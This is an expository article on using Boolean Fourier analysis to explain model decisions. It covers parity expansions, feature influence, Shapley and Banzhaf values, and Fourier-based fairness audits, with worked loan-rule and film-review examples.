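# What Boolean Fourier analysis can and cannot reveal about model decisions

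## Model decisions as functions of bits and their Fourier expansion

Boolean Fourier analysis is a way to study functions of yes/no variables by writing them as weighted sums of parity functions, which are products of variables coded as +1 or −1. Theoretical computer scientists use it to study circuits, voting rules and learning algorithms. More recently, machine learning researchers have used it to explain model decisions.

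Many model decisions depend on yes/no features. A lender's model may check whether an applicant has a steady income, a clean repayment record and little debt. A film review classifier gives a different score when a word is removed. Someone who has to explain such a decision wants to know which features produced it, and whether they acted individually or only in combination. They also need to know how many times they must run the model to find out, and how much computation this takes.

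### Parity functions and the expansion

Suppose a model takes n features x₁, …, xₙ, each equal to +1 for yes and −1 for no. Its output f(x) is +1 or −1 for a yes/no decision and any real number for a score. For a set S of features, the parity function χ_S is the product of the features in S. It equals +1 when an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. For the empty set, χ_S is the constant 1.

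Every function f of n bits is a weighted sum of parity functions, and in only one way:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x)

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets of features. This is the Fourier expansion of f, the number f̂(S) is its Fourier coefficient on S, and the full list of coefficients is its spectrum. The standard textbook, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014), proves that the expansion exists by constructing it. For any input a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 equals 1 at x = a and 0 at every other input, so multiplying this product by f(a) and summing over all a gives f. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only products of distinct features, which are parity functions. The expansion is unique because the 2ⁿ parity functions span the space of functions on 2ⁿ inputs, which has dimension 2ⁿ, so they form a basis.

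Building a polynomial input by input is laborious, and there is a shorter way to get a single coefficient. If two parity functions χ_S and χ_T are multiplied together, any feature in both sets cancels, because its square is 1. What remains is the parity of the features that lie in exactly one of the sets. Over uniformly random inputs each feature is an independent fair coin, so this product averages to 0 unless S and T are the same set. Multiplying the expansion by χ_S and averaging therefore removes every term but one:

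f̂(S) = E[f(x) χ_S(x)]

A Fourier coefficient is the correlation between f and χ_S. For a yes/no decision, it equals the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so a coefficient of ½ means they agree on 75% of inputs. The inputs are assumed to be uniformly random, meaning that every combination of answers is equally likely, which is not true of real applicants.

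By the same cancellation, the average of f(x)² equals the sum of the squared coefficients (Parseval's identity). For a yes/no decision, f(x)² is always 1, so the squared coefficients add up to 1. The empty set's coefficient is the average output, so the squared coefficients of all the other sets add up to the variance of f.

### A loan rule worked by hand

Suppose a lender approves an application when at least two of three conditions hold: steady income (x₁), clean repayment record (x₂) and low debt (x₃). There are eight possible applicants. Each of the last three columns shows the decision multiplied by a parity function, and the column's average is a Fourier coefficient.

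| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | decision f | f·x₁ | f·x₁x₂ | f·x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve (+1) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| yes | yes | no | approve (+1) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| yes | no | yes | approve (+1) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| no | yes | yes | approve (+1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| yes | no | no | refuse (−1) | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| no | yes | no | refuse (−1) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| no | no | yes | refuse (−1) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
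| no | no | no | refuse (−1) | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| | | **average** | 0 | ½ | 0 | −½ |

The rule treats the three conditions alike, so the remaining coefficients follow by symmetry, and

f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The squares are four quarters, which add up to 1 as Parseval's identity requires.

The constant term is zero because the rule approves exactly half of the eight applicants. The coefficient ½ on steady income means that the decision matches that condition for six of the eight applicants. The pairs have coefficient 0 because knowing only whether an applicant's first two answers match does not help predict the decision. Matching answers are equally often both "yes", which leads to approval, and both "no", which leads to refusal. When the answers differ, the decision depends on the third condition, which is met half the time.

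The triple term is harder to put into words. The three single terms add up to 1½ for an applicant who meets all three conditions and to ½ for one who meets two. The term −½x₁x₂x₃ brings both totals to 1, because meeting a third condition doesn't change the decision.

Two conditions can interact, meaning that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects, even though the expansion has no pair terms. When x₃ = −1 (the applicant has high debt), the rule becomes −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂, which approves only if both other conditions hold. When x₃ = +1, it becomes ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂, which approves if either holds. The pair terms in these two expressions have opposite signs and cancel when averaged over all applicants.

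### Degree and sparsity

A common measure of how simple a spectrum is is the function's degree, which *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) defines as the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient. A constant has degree 0, a decision that copies one feature has degree 1, and the loan rule has degree 3. A function that depends on only k of its features (a k-junta) has degree at most k. For example, a rule that outputs −1 when three answers all agree and +1 otherwise depends on all three answers but has degree 2, because its expansion is ½ − ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃ − ½x₂x₃.

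*Parity Decision Trees of Depth $O(4^d \log\|\widehat f\|_1)$ for Boolean Functions* (2026) uses the strict definition of sparsity, the number of nonzero Fourier coefficients. The loan rule has four. Neither sparsity nor degree determines the other. For example, the parity of 100 features has degree 100 but only one nonzero coefficient.

Counting every nonzero coefficient is often too strict a measure of sparsity for explaining models. If a lender requires ten conditions to all hold, all 1,024 coefficients of that rule are nonzero, but each one except the constant term is only 1/512. In *SPEX*, a method for explaining the outputs of language models, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) instead call a function sparse if most of its coefficients are approximately zero. Dropping the small terms generally makes the explanation inexact. An explanation of a yes/no decision that has two or three parity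 terms is always an approximation, because no yes/no function has exactly two or three nonzero coefficients, a result O'Donnell sets as an exercise.

### The model function and the value function

An analyst can expand either of two functions. The model function is the model's output as a function of all its possible binary inputs. Its coefficients support global statements, such as "the decision matches steady income for three quarters of all possible applicants". The value function is the model's output on one input, such as one applicant or one sentence, as a function of which features are kept and which are masked. Its coefficients are local because they describe only that input.

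"Her acting never fails to impress", a sentence used by Kang and colleagues, shows the difference. For the model function, consider four reviews built from two choices. Let x₁ be +1 for "always" and −1 for "never", and x₂ be +1 for "impresses" and −1 for "fails to impress". A classifier that gets all four reviews right outputs +1 for "always impresses" and "never fails to impress", and −1 for the other two. Its model function is x₁x₂, so the only nonzero coefficient is on the pair. "Never" on its own has coefficient 0 because it occurs in one favourable review and one unfavourable one.

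The value function starts from the single sentence and hides words from the classifier. With six words there are 64 maskings. Kang and colleagues note that masking "never" turns the score from positive to negative, which is what one would expect of "Her acting … fails to impress". To keep the arithmetic short, leave the other four words in place and suppose that the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

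| "never" | "fails" | score |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 3 |
| masked | kept | −3 |
| kept | masked | −1 |
| masked | masked | 1 |

The variables z₁ and z₂ stand for "never" and "fails", and each is +1 if its word is kept and −1 if it is masked. The value function is z₁ + 2z₁z₂. On average over the maskings, keeping "never" raises the score by 2 and keeping "fails" makes no difference. The largest term, 2z₁z₂, depends on both words together, so a method that only scores words one at a time cannot represent it.

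The value function also depends on how masking is defined. For a language model, masking a word usually means replacing it with a special mask symbol. For the loan rule, suppose masking a condition means treating it as unmet. Two applicants judged by the same rule can then have different local explanations. If an applicant meets all three conditions, the value function is identical to the loan rule. If an applicant meets only the first two, the value function is −½ + ½z₁ + ½z₂ + ½z₁z₂, which omits the third condition because it is unmet whether masked or not.

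Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, argue that for a large family of explanation methods, a network can be treated exactly as a function of bits, even though most networks take real numbers as inputs. These methods, which include the widely used SHAP and LIME, hold one input fixed and only keep or remove each of its features, so an input with n features gives 2ⁿ possible combinations, whatever its original values were. The function's output must be a number. For a classifier, researchers commonly use the logit, the raw score of a class before its conversion to a probability. For generated text, Kang and colleagues measure how probable the model's original answer remains when part of the input is masked.

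Local statements can also come from the model function. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) decomposes the whole model once, then evaluates the terms at whichever input needs explaining. For the applicant who meets only the first two conditions, the four terms of the loan rule are ½, ½, −½ and ½, which sum to 1, an approval. The absence of low debt counts against approval here, whereas it played no part in the value function's account of the same applicant, which used masking.

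Papers code features differently, which matters when comparing the signs of their coefficients. Zhang and colleagues write +1 for a kept feature and −1 for a removed one. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a successor to SPEX, uses a formula that amounts to the opposite coding. Switching between the two flips the sign of every coefficient on a set of odd size and leaves all magnitudes unchanged.

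### Surrogates and faithfulness

A spectrum with thousands of terms is no more readable than the model. In practice one fits a surrogate, a simpler function g that approximates the model's outputs, and explains the surrogate instead. This is only worth doing if g is close to f, and the usual measure of closeness is faithfulness:

R² = 1 − E[(g(x) − f(x))²] / Var[f]

The average runs over random inputs for a model function and over random masks for a value function. A perfect surrogate has R² = 1, and a constant equal to the average output has R² = 0. R² is negative when a surrogate does worse than that constant. Butler and colleagues cite negative R² values for SHAP scores used as a surrogate.

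By Parseval's identity, the average squared error between g and f equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. Zhang and colleagues use this to argue that squared error is the natural measure for explanations of this kind. If a surrogate keeps the constant and some other terms of f exactly and drops the rest, its R² is the share of the variance in the terms it keeps. For the film review above, the variance is 1² + 2² = 5. The surrogate z₁, which depends only on "never", has an R² of 0.2, while the pair term alone would have an R² of 0.8.

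R² and decision accuracy are different measures. Dropping the triple term from the loan rule lowers R² to 0.75, but the sign of ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ still gives the correct decision for all eight applicants.

Averaging over all masks tests whether an explanation of one input also predicts what the model does when some features are masked. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive test signals, and explains this with weights of 1, 1 and 2. From these weights, a doctor would expect a recommendation of about 2 units without the third signal, but the network might give 3. The explanation would then be exact for the patient's actual record but wrong once the third signal is removed, and an R² over all masks would reflect that error. With many features there are too many masks to run, so researchers estimate R² from a sample.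 Kang and colleagues use 10,000 random test masks for each input.

### Access to the model and the cost of brute force

What an analyst can learn about a model depends on the kind of access they have. With random examples, the analyst receives pairs of inputs and model outputs but does not choose the inputs. A log of past loan decisions gives this kind of access, although the theory usually assumes uniformly random applicants. With query access, the analyst can run the model on any input they choose. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, traces both kinds of access to Leslie Valiant's founding 1984 paper.

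An analyst with query access can directly measure a feature's influence, the probability that flipping it flips the decision, by submitting pairs of applications that differ in one answer. A log of a million uniformly random applications with 100 binary features each will almost certainly contain no such pair. Value functions are easier to compare this way, because an analyst who can run the model can choose which features to mask.

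Estimating a single coefficient takes few examples under either kind of access. Since f̂(S) is an average of f(x)χ_S(x), it can be estimated from a random sample of inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 random examples of a yes/no decision are enough to estimate the coefficient to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

Computing every coefficient becomes infeasible as the number of features grows. A form with 13 yes/no questions has 2¹³ = 8,192 possible inputs and as many coefficients. With query access, running the model on all 8,192 inputs determines the whole spectrum, and a laptop can do the arithmetic in well under a second. With random examples, one would need about 79,000 on average to see every input. Both are feasible. With 100 features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and running the model on every input would take about 40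 million billion years at a million runs per second.

Finding the large coefficients can also take a great deal of computing time even when it requires few runs of the model. Applied to every set at once, the same bound shows that about 14,600 random examples are enough to determine all 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. But finding the large ones by going through the sets one at a time would require computing 2¹⁰⁰ averages. Servedio notes that in learning theory more generally, a modest number of examples is often enough to determine a good hypothesis, but finding that hypothesis can still be computationally hard.

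No method avoids these numbers for arbitrary functions. If the outputs follow no pattern, the only way to know the output on an input is to run the model on it. Every practical method therefore assumes some structure, most often low degree, sparsity or dependence on few features, and its results are reliable only to the extent that the assumption holds. When it does hold, the method needs far fewer runs. Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs roughly 20,000 runs for an input with 100 features and interactions among up to five of them, even though there are about 79 million sets of five or fewer features.

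### From Walsh functions to explanations of language models

O'Donnell traces this Fourier expansion to Joseph Walsh, who in 1923 introduced a family of functions with values ±1 as an alternative to sines and cosines. Engineers and mathematicians began applying it to Boolean functions in the 1950s, at first to classify switching circuits. Interest among computer scientists then faded until 1988, when Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial used it to prove that in any reasonably balanced yes/no voting rule, some voter must have more than minimal influence.

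Soon afterwards, Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan showed how to learn an unknown function from random examples by estimating only its low-degree coefficients, provided that the rest contribute little. In 1993, Eyal Kushilevitz and Mansour published a method that uses queries to find large coefficients of any degree, building on an algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin had devised for cryptography. Both groups estimated coefficients to predict the function's outputs, not to explain them.

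Explanation methods based on Fourier analysis use the coefficients themselves as the explanation. Zhang and colleagues made this connection explicit in 2022 by recasting the search for a truthful explanation as learning a chosen part of the Fourier spectrum. In 2025, SPEX handled inputs of around 1,000 features, while earlier methods for scoring interactions had been limited to about 20. ProxySPEX then cut the number of model runs by a factor of about ten. In its tests on film reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full fitted expansion.

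## Influence as a measure of feature importance

A simple way to test whether a feature matters is to change it and see whether the decision changes. A feature is pivotal on an input if flipping it there flips the decision. The influence of feature i on a yes/no decision f is the probability that i is pivotal on a uniformly random input:

Inf_i(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x⊕i)]

Here x⊕i is x with feature i flipped. Banakh and Michno (2026), in *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis*, credit Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial with introducing influence in 1985.

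The loan rule approves an applicant when at least two of three conditions hold, so steady income is pivotal when exactly one of the other two holds. This is true for four of the eight applicants, which gives steady income an influence of ½. By symmetry, the other two conditions also have influence ½.

*On the sum of L1 influences* (2013) describes the same quantity geometrically. It treats the inputs as corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one feature. The influence of feature i is the fraction of edges in direction i along which the decision changes. The loan rule's cube has four edges in each direction, and the decision changes along two of them.

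### The spectral form

The spectrum gives every influence directly. Let D_i f(x) be half the difference between the output with feature i set to +1 and the output with it set to −1, while the other features stay as they are in x. A parity function whose set leaves out i has the same value both times, so it cancels. If the set S contains i, the parity function changes sign, and half the difference is the parity of the remaining features. Therefore

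D_i f(x) = Σ_{S∋i} f̂(S) χ_{S∖i}(x)

where the sum runs over all sets that contain i. For a yes/no decision, D_i f(x) is +1 or −1 where feature i is pivotal and 0 elsewhere. Its square is 1 exactly where i is pivotal, so the average of the square is the influence. By Parseval's identity, that average is also a sum of squared coefficients:

Inf_i(f) = Σ_{S∋i} f̂(S)²

Steady income appears in two terms of the loan rule, ½x₁ and −½x₁x₂x₃, and ¼ + ¼ = ½.

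When the output is a score, there is no decision to flip. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) defines influence for such functions as the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain the feature. This equals a quarter of the average squared change in the score when the feature flips. For the film review with value function z₁ + 2z₁z₂, the influence of "never" is 1 + 4 = 5 and that of "fails" is 4. Keeping "fails" makes no difference to the average score, but it changes the score by 4 on each masking, up or down depending on whether "never" is kept.

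The total influence I(f) is the sum of the influences of all n features. Each squared coefficient counts once for every feature in its set, so

I(f) = Σ_S |S| f̂(S)²

The total influence of a yes/no decision is the average number of pivotal features on a random input. It ranges from 0 for a constant decision to n for the parity of all n features. The loan rule has total influence 1½ because six of the eight applicants have two pivotal conditions each and the other two have none. Ehud Friedgut proved that a decision with small total influence is close to a junta, a decision that depends on only a few features.

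### Influence and direction

Influence measures how often flipping a feature changes the decision, but not the direction of the change. A rule that approves exactly the people with a steady income and a rule that approves exactly the people without one both give income an influence of 1.

A rule is monotone if changing an answer from no to yes never turns an approval into a refusal, so the direction of each feature's possible effect is known in advance. D_i f(x) is then always 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its average is the influence. The average of D_i f(x) is also f̂({i}), because every other term in its expansion averages to 0. Influence therefore equals the single-feature coefficient for a monotone rule, and both are ½ for each condition of the loan rule. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026), a paper on estimating monotone functions, also notes that these coefficients are never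 negative.

The argument holds as long as each feature always pushes the decision in the same direction. If answering "yes" to a question can only hurt an applicant, that question's coefficient is negative and its influence is the coefficient's absolute value. Every scorecard that adds up points and compares the total with a cutoff meets this condition, because the sign of a feature's weight determines which way it pushes.

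An analyst who has only a log of past decisions can still estimate each feature's influence if the rule is known to be monotone, because the influence then equals its single-feature coefficient. Such a log almost never shows the effect of flipping one feature, but it is enough to estimate these coefficients. With 100 features, about 7,900 decisions on uniformly random inputs give every influence to within 0.05 with 99% confidence.

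The single-feature coefficient is the share of inputs on which a "yes" helps minus the share on which it hurts, while influence is the sum of the two shares. The coefficient's absolute value therefore never exceeds the influence, and both shares can be calculated from the two numbers. In the four film reviews with model function x₁x₂, the word "never" helps in half of the reviews and hurts in the other half, so its coefficient is 0 and its influence is 1.

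### The cost of estimating influence

An analyst who can query the model can estimate a feature's influence by drawing random inputs, flipping the feature in each and calculating the fraction of decisions that change. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) random inputs are enough to bring the estimate within ε of the true influence with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose an analyst wants 99% confidence that the estimated influences of 100 features are all within 0.05 of their true values. If each estimate is allowed a failure probability of 0.01/100 = 0.0001, the analyst needs 1,981 random inputs, which can be reused for every feature. The model runs once on each input and once on each of the 100 versions of it with one feature flipped, for a total of 1,981 × 101, or about 200,000 runs. With 1,000 features, the analyst needs only about 2,440 inputs but about 2.4 million runs.

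This guarantee is additive, so the estimate may be off by 0.05 whatever the true influence is. That is accurate enough for a feature with influence ½, but not for one with influence 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. There is a 99.8% chance that the rarer feature is not pivotal on any of the 1,981 inputs. The estimate is then 0, which satisfies the guarantee but is also what the analyst would get for a feature that the model ignores. The analyst would need about 3.1 million random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the feature change the decision at least once. Features this rarely pivotal can still be important, for instance as parts of a trigger that someone has hidden in the model.

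### A selector and a long AND

Suppose a lender offers eight loan products. Three yes/no answers determine which product an applicant wants, and each product has one condition of its own. The lender approves the application if the condition for that product holds. Computer scientists call this kind of function a selector, with three address bits (the answers) and eight data bits (the conditions).

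Each data bit has influence 1/8, because it is pivotal exactly when the address selects it. Each address bit has influence 1/2, because flipping it selects another product, whose condition has a different answer half the time. The Fourier spectrum gives the same values, since it has 64 nonzero coefficients of size 1/8, and each data bit belongs to 8 of the corresponding sets and each address bit to 32.

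On any one application, a single data bit determines the outcome and the other seven are irrelevant, but the list of influences does not show this. If an applicant fails the condition for the sixth product, the list gives that condition an influence of 1/8, the same as the seven conditions that had no bearing on the case. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020) states the general rule that a feature's influence is the average of its influences in the functions obtained by fixing some of the other features in every possible way. With the address fixed, the influence of a data bit is 1 for one address and 0 for the other seven, which averages to 1/8.

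Influence is harder to use as a measure of importance when the function is an AND. If a lender requires n conditions to all hold, each condition is pivotal only when the other n − 1 hold, so each has influence 2^−(n−1). That is 1/512 for ten conditions and 2⁻²⁰ for 21. Yet every condition is decisive for an applicant who meets them all, because an applicant who failed any one would be denied the loan.

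These values are small partly because the applicants are drawn uniformly at random. Banakh and Michno point out that uniform inputs rarely contain many more yeses than noes. If each of the ten conditions held independently for 90% of applicants, each would be pivotal with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

Long ANDs are also difficult for other methods that start from random inputs. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, considers a learner whose rule must stay correct even when an adversary flips up to ρ bits of each test input. For ANDs, the number of uniformly random examples the learner needs grows exponentially with ρ, even if it can also query inputs close to those examples, as an analyst does to estimate influence. Starting from a well-chosen input is far more effective. An analyst who knows that an applicant with 100 yeses gets the loan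 can identify every condition of an AND in 100 runs by flipping each answer in turn.

Influence therefore shows whether a feature is pivotal in a single decision only when it equals 0, meaning the feature is pivotal on no input, or 1, meaning it is pivotal on every input. At any value in between, the feature may or may not be pivotal in that decision.

An analyst can test a single decision directly by flipping each of its n features in turn, which takes n + 1 runs and shows exactly which features are pivotal. However, a decision may have no pivotal features. If a loan has ten required conditions, 1,013 of the 1,024 possible applicants fail at least two, and no single change would get them the loan. The failed conditions clearly explain these refusals, but flipping one feature at a time does not identify them.

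Influence is better suited to predicting totals over many inputs. Abbe and colleagues trained networks on functions related to the selector while holding one feature at +1, then let that feature vary in testing. They hypothesised that a network would learn the lowest-degree function that fits the training data, which is the original function with +1 substituted for the frozen feature. If so, half the mean squared error in testing equals that feature's influence. In their experiments, the errors of transformers and simpler layered networks closely matched this prediction. Abbe and colleagues also proved it for linear regression models.

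### Influence in audits

Real applicants have correlated features, many of which take more than two values. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) proposed a measure for this setting, called QII. It requires query access to the model and a dataset of people. QII replaces one feature of a person's record with a value drawn at random from the dataset, keeps the other features fixed, and measures how often the classification changes. For uniformly random yes/no features, the average QII is half the influence, because the random value matches the old one half the time.

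Datta and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on US census records to predict income. When gender was one of the inputs, its average QII ranged from 0.012 for a random forest to 0.044 for a support vector machine. Removing gender necessarily reduced its QII to 0, but the correlation between gender and the logistic regression model's output fell only from 0.218 to 0.215, because other features carried much of the same information. Testing whether a model uses gender therefore requires changing the input, since a correlation in a log of decisions cannot settle the question. With 37,000 samples, computing average QII took about a second for three of the four classifiers and 323 seconds for the support vector machine, which is slow to run.

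However, changing one feature at a time explained few individual decisions. More than half of the 19,537 people evaluated had a QII of zero for every feature, like a loan applicant who fails two of the ten conditions. Datta and colleagues therefore also randomised several features together and divided the joint effect among them using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory.

Many fairness audits measure the statistical parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates, rather than influence. If the features are independent and uniformly random, the gap equals the size of the sensitive feature's single-feature coefficient, which can be far smaller than its influence. Suppose a lender approves only men with a steady income and women without one. Men and women get loans at the same rate, so the gap is 0, yet gender is pivotal for every applicant. When features are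 correlated, a feature with no influence can still have a gap. In the census experiment, the disparity between men and women under logistic regression was slightly higher without gender as an input (0.295) than with it (0.286).

In *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2025) estimate a model's parity gap and robustness from its Fourier coefficients. Their auditor, AFA, queries the model to find its large coefficients. It repeatedly splits the collection of all feature sets and discards the parts whose squared coefficients have a small sum. It then inserts these large coefficients into a formula for each property. The procedure does not require knowing the model's type.

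Robustness here concerns random errors in the input. If each feature flips independently with probability ε, the decision changes with probability

½ − ½ Σ_S (1 − 2ε)^|S| f̂(S)²

For the loan rule with ε = 0.1, the probability that random errors change the decision is 0.136. When ε is small, this probability is close to ε times the total influence, which gives 0.15 here. Total influence therefore measures how quickly the probability rises as ε increases from zero.

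The formulas printed by Ajarra and colleagues contain mistakes. They give the sum alone as the probability of a change, which would make that probability 1 for a model that always returns the same answer. Their equation for the parity gap gives a value above 1 for a model that ignores the sensitive feature and approves half of each of two equally large groups, although the true gap is 0.

The experiments compare AFA's estimates with values computed from full datasets. For logistic regression on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, AFA's average error in the parity gap was 0.006, compared with 0.077 for uniform sampling. The advantage was smaller on a dataset about drug use, 0.220 compared with 0.254. AFA had the lowest error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but the neural network results are identical for two different datasets, as are the random forest results, so the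 table may contain a copying error. For robustness, with 1,000 samples, AFA's errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.139 and those of uniform sampling from 0.033 to 0.333, but the mistake in the robustness formula makes these figures hard to interpret. When inputs are uniformly random, the parity gap depends on a single coefficient that a small random sample is enough to estimate, so it does not require a search of the spectrum.

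An audit describes the model tested, but the model's owner may later change it. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study an auditor who knows which class of models the replacement will come from. The auditor uses labelled samples, without Fourier analysis, to estimate the parity gap and identify the replacements that would preserve it. They prove that this is possible for every finite class. However, a replacement that preserves the gap can still change a feature's influence. Suppose half of men and half of women have a steady income, and a lender approves everyone who has one. If the lender switched to approving men with a steady income and women without a steady income, the gap would stay at 0 while the influence of gender rose from 0 to 1.

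## Shapley, Banzhaf and interaction scores read from the spectrum

Influence describes how a model behaves across all its inputs. To explain a single output, analysts more often use Shapley values, which divide the output among the features that produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In SHAP, features replace the members and a value function v replaces the earnings, where v(T) is the model's output when the features in T are kept and all others are masked.

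### The Shapley value and its axioms

Suppose every feature is masked at first, and an analyst unmasks them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output at the moment i is unmasked:

φᵢ(v) = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The sum runs over all sets T that leave out i. The first factor is the probability that exactly the features in T come before i in the order.

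In the film review, the score is 1 with both "never" and "fails" masked. If "never" is unmasked first, the score drops to −1, and then unmasking "fails" raises it to 3. If "fails" is unmasked first, the score drops to −3, and then unmasking "never" raises it to 3. "Never" changes the score by −2 in one order and +6 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. "Fails" changes it by +4 and −4, so its Shapley value is 0.

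*Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) lists four properties of Shapley values. Efficiency means the values add up to the difference between the output with every feature kept and the output with every feature masked. In the film review, 2 + 0 equals 3 − 1. Symmetry means two interchangeable features get equal values. The null player property means a feature that never changes the output gets 0. Linearity means the values for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of the values for each function. Game theorists call these properties axioms because Shapley proved that no other way of assigning values has all four.

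### Reading the values from the spectrum

The axioms determine the Shapley values of a parity function without any averaging. If a kept feature is coded as +1 and a masked one as −1, the parity function χ_S for a non-empty set S equals 1 when every feature is kept. When every feature is masked, it equals 1 if |S| is even and −1 if |S| is odd. By efficiency, the Shapley values add up to the difference between these two outputs, which is 0 in the even case and 2 in the odd case. Features outside S get 0 because they never change the output. The features in S are interchangeable, so each gets 0 if |S| is even and 2/|S| if it is odd.

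Every value function is a weighted sum of parity functions, so linearity gives the general formula:

φᵢ(v) = 2 Σ v̂(S)/|S|, over all sets S of odd size that contain i

This argument also proves that the Shapley value is unique, because the axioms determine every step. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite coding, so its formula begins with −2 instead of 2.

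The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s for weighted voting, averages the same changes in output but gives every set T equal weight. The single-feature coefficient is half that average, so the Banzhaf value is 2v̂({i}) and does not depend on any other coefficient. The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, linearity and the null player property, but not efficiency.

If an applicant meets all three conditions of the loan rule and masked conditions count as unmet, the value function is the rule itself, ½z₁ + ½z₂ + ½z₃ − ½z₁z₂z₃. Each condition has a Shapley value of 2(½ − ⅙) = ⅔, and the three values add up to 2, the difference between a refusal (−1) and an approval (+1). Each condition has a Banzhaf value of 1, so the Banzhaf values add up to 3.

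Banzhaf values have the advantage of coming directly from the surrogate with the highest R² over uniformly random masks, among those that add up separate feature effects. This surrogate keeps only the constant and the single-feature Fourier coefficients, and each feature's Banzhaf value is twice its coefficient.

### Möbius coefficients

Shapley's original proof used a different set of building blocks. As *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) recounts, he wrote each value function as a weighted sum of unanimity games. The unanimity game of a set S outputs 1 if every feature in S is kept and 0 otherwise, so it is an AND. Its weight is the Möbius coefficient m(S), although Shapley did not use that name. The output v(T) is the sum of m(S) over all sets S contained in T, and inverting this relation gives

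m(S) = Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(L)

In the film review, the Möbius coefficients are 1 for the empty set, −2 for "never", −4 for "fails" and 8 for the pair. They add up to 3, the score of the full sentence.

By symmetry, the features of an AND share its weight equally, so the Shapley value φᵢ is the sum of m(S)/|S| over all sets S that contain i. This gives −2 + 8/2 = 2 for "never" and −4 + 8/2 = 0 for "fails", as before. The Banzhaf value instead gives each feature in S a share of m(S)/2^(|S|−1), which is much smaller when S is large.

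An AND of the features in S equals the product of the factors (1 + zᵢ)/2, and multiplying out the brackets converts Möbius coefficients into Fourier coefficients:

v̂(T) = Σ_{S⊇T} m(S)/2^|S|

The Fourier coefficients give the Möbius coefficients through m(S) = 2^|S| Σ_{T⊇S} (−1)^{|T|−|S|} v̂(T). A function can be sparse in one form and not in the other. An AND of ten features has one nonzero Möbius coefficient and 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients. The parity of ten features has one nonzero Fourier coefficient and 1,024 nonzero Möbius coefficients, the largest of which has the value 1,024.

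Möbius coefficients are easier to put into words than Fourier coefficients, because each one describes what happens when certain features are all present, but they are harder to estimate from noisy outputs. If each output has an independent error with variance σ², the error in m(S) has variance 2^|S|σ², because m(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all outputs, so its error is smaller than that of any one output. Kang and colleagues say an earlier method for finding large Möbius coefficients failed in practice because of this amplified noise, and SPEX searches for Fourier coefficients instead.

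### Comparison with influence

The measures give very different results on the same value function:

| value function | feature | influence | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parity of two, z₁z₂ | either | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| parity of three, z₁z₂z₃ | any | 1 | 0 | ⅔ |
| loan rule | any | ½ | 1 | ⅔ |
| ten required conditions | any | 1/512 | 1/256 | 1/5 |
| film review | "never" | 5 | 2 | 2 |
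| film review | "fails" | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Flipping any feature of a parity function always changes the output, so every influence is 1. The Banzhaf values are 0 because each feature raises the output as often as it lowers it. The Shapley values depend on whether the number of features is odd. With two features, the output is 1 both when everything is kept and when everything is masked, so each Shapley value is 0. With three, the output is −1 when everything is masked and 1 when everything is kept, and each feature gets a third of the difference.

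When a loan requires all ten conditions, each condition's Banzhaf value is tiny for the same reason its influence is. Each condition's Shapley value is 1/5, which seems a more sensible account of why an applicant who met all ten got the loan.

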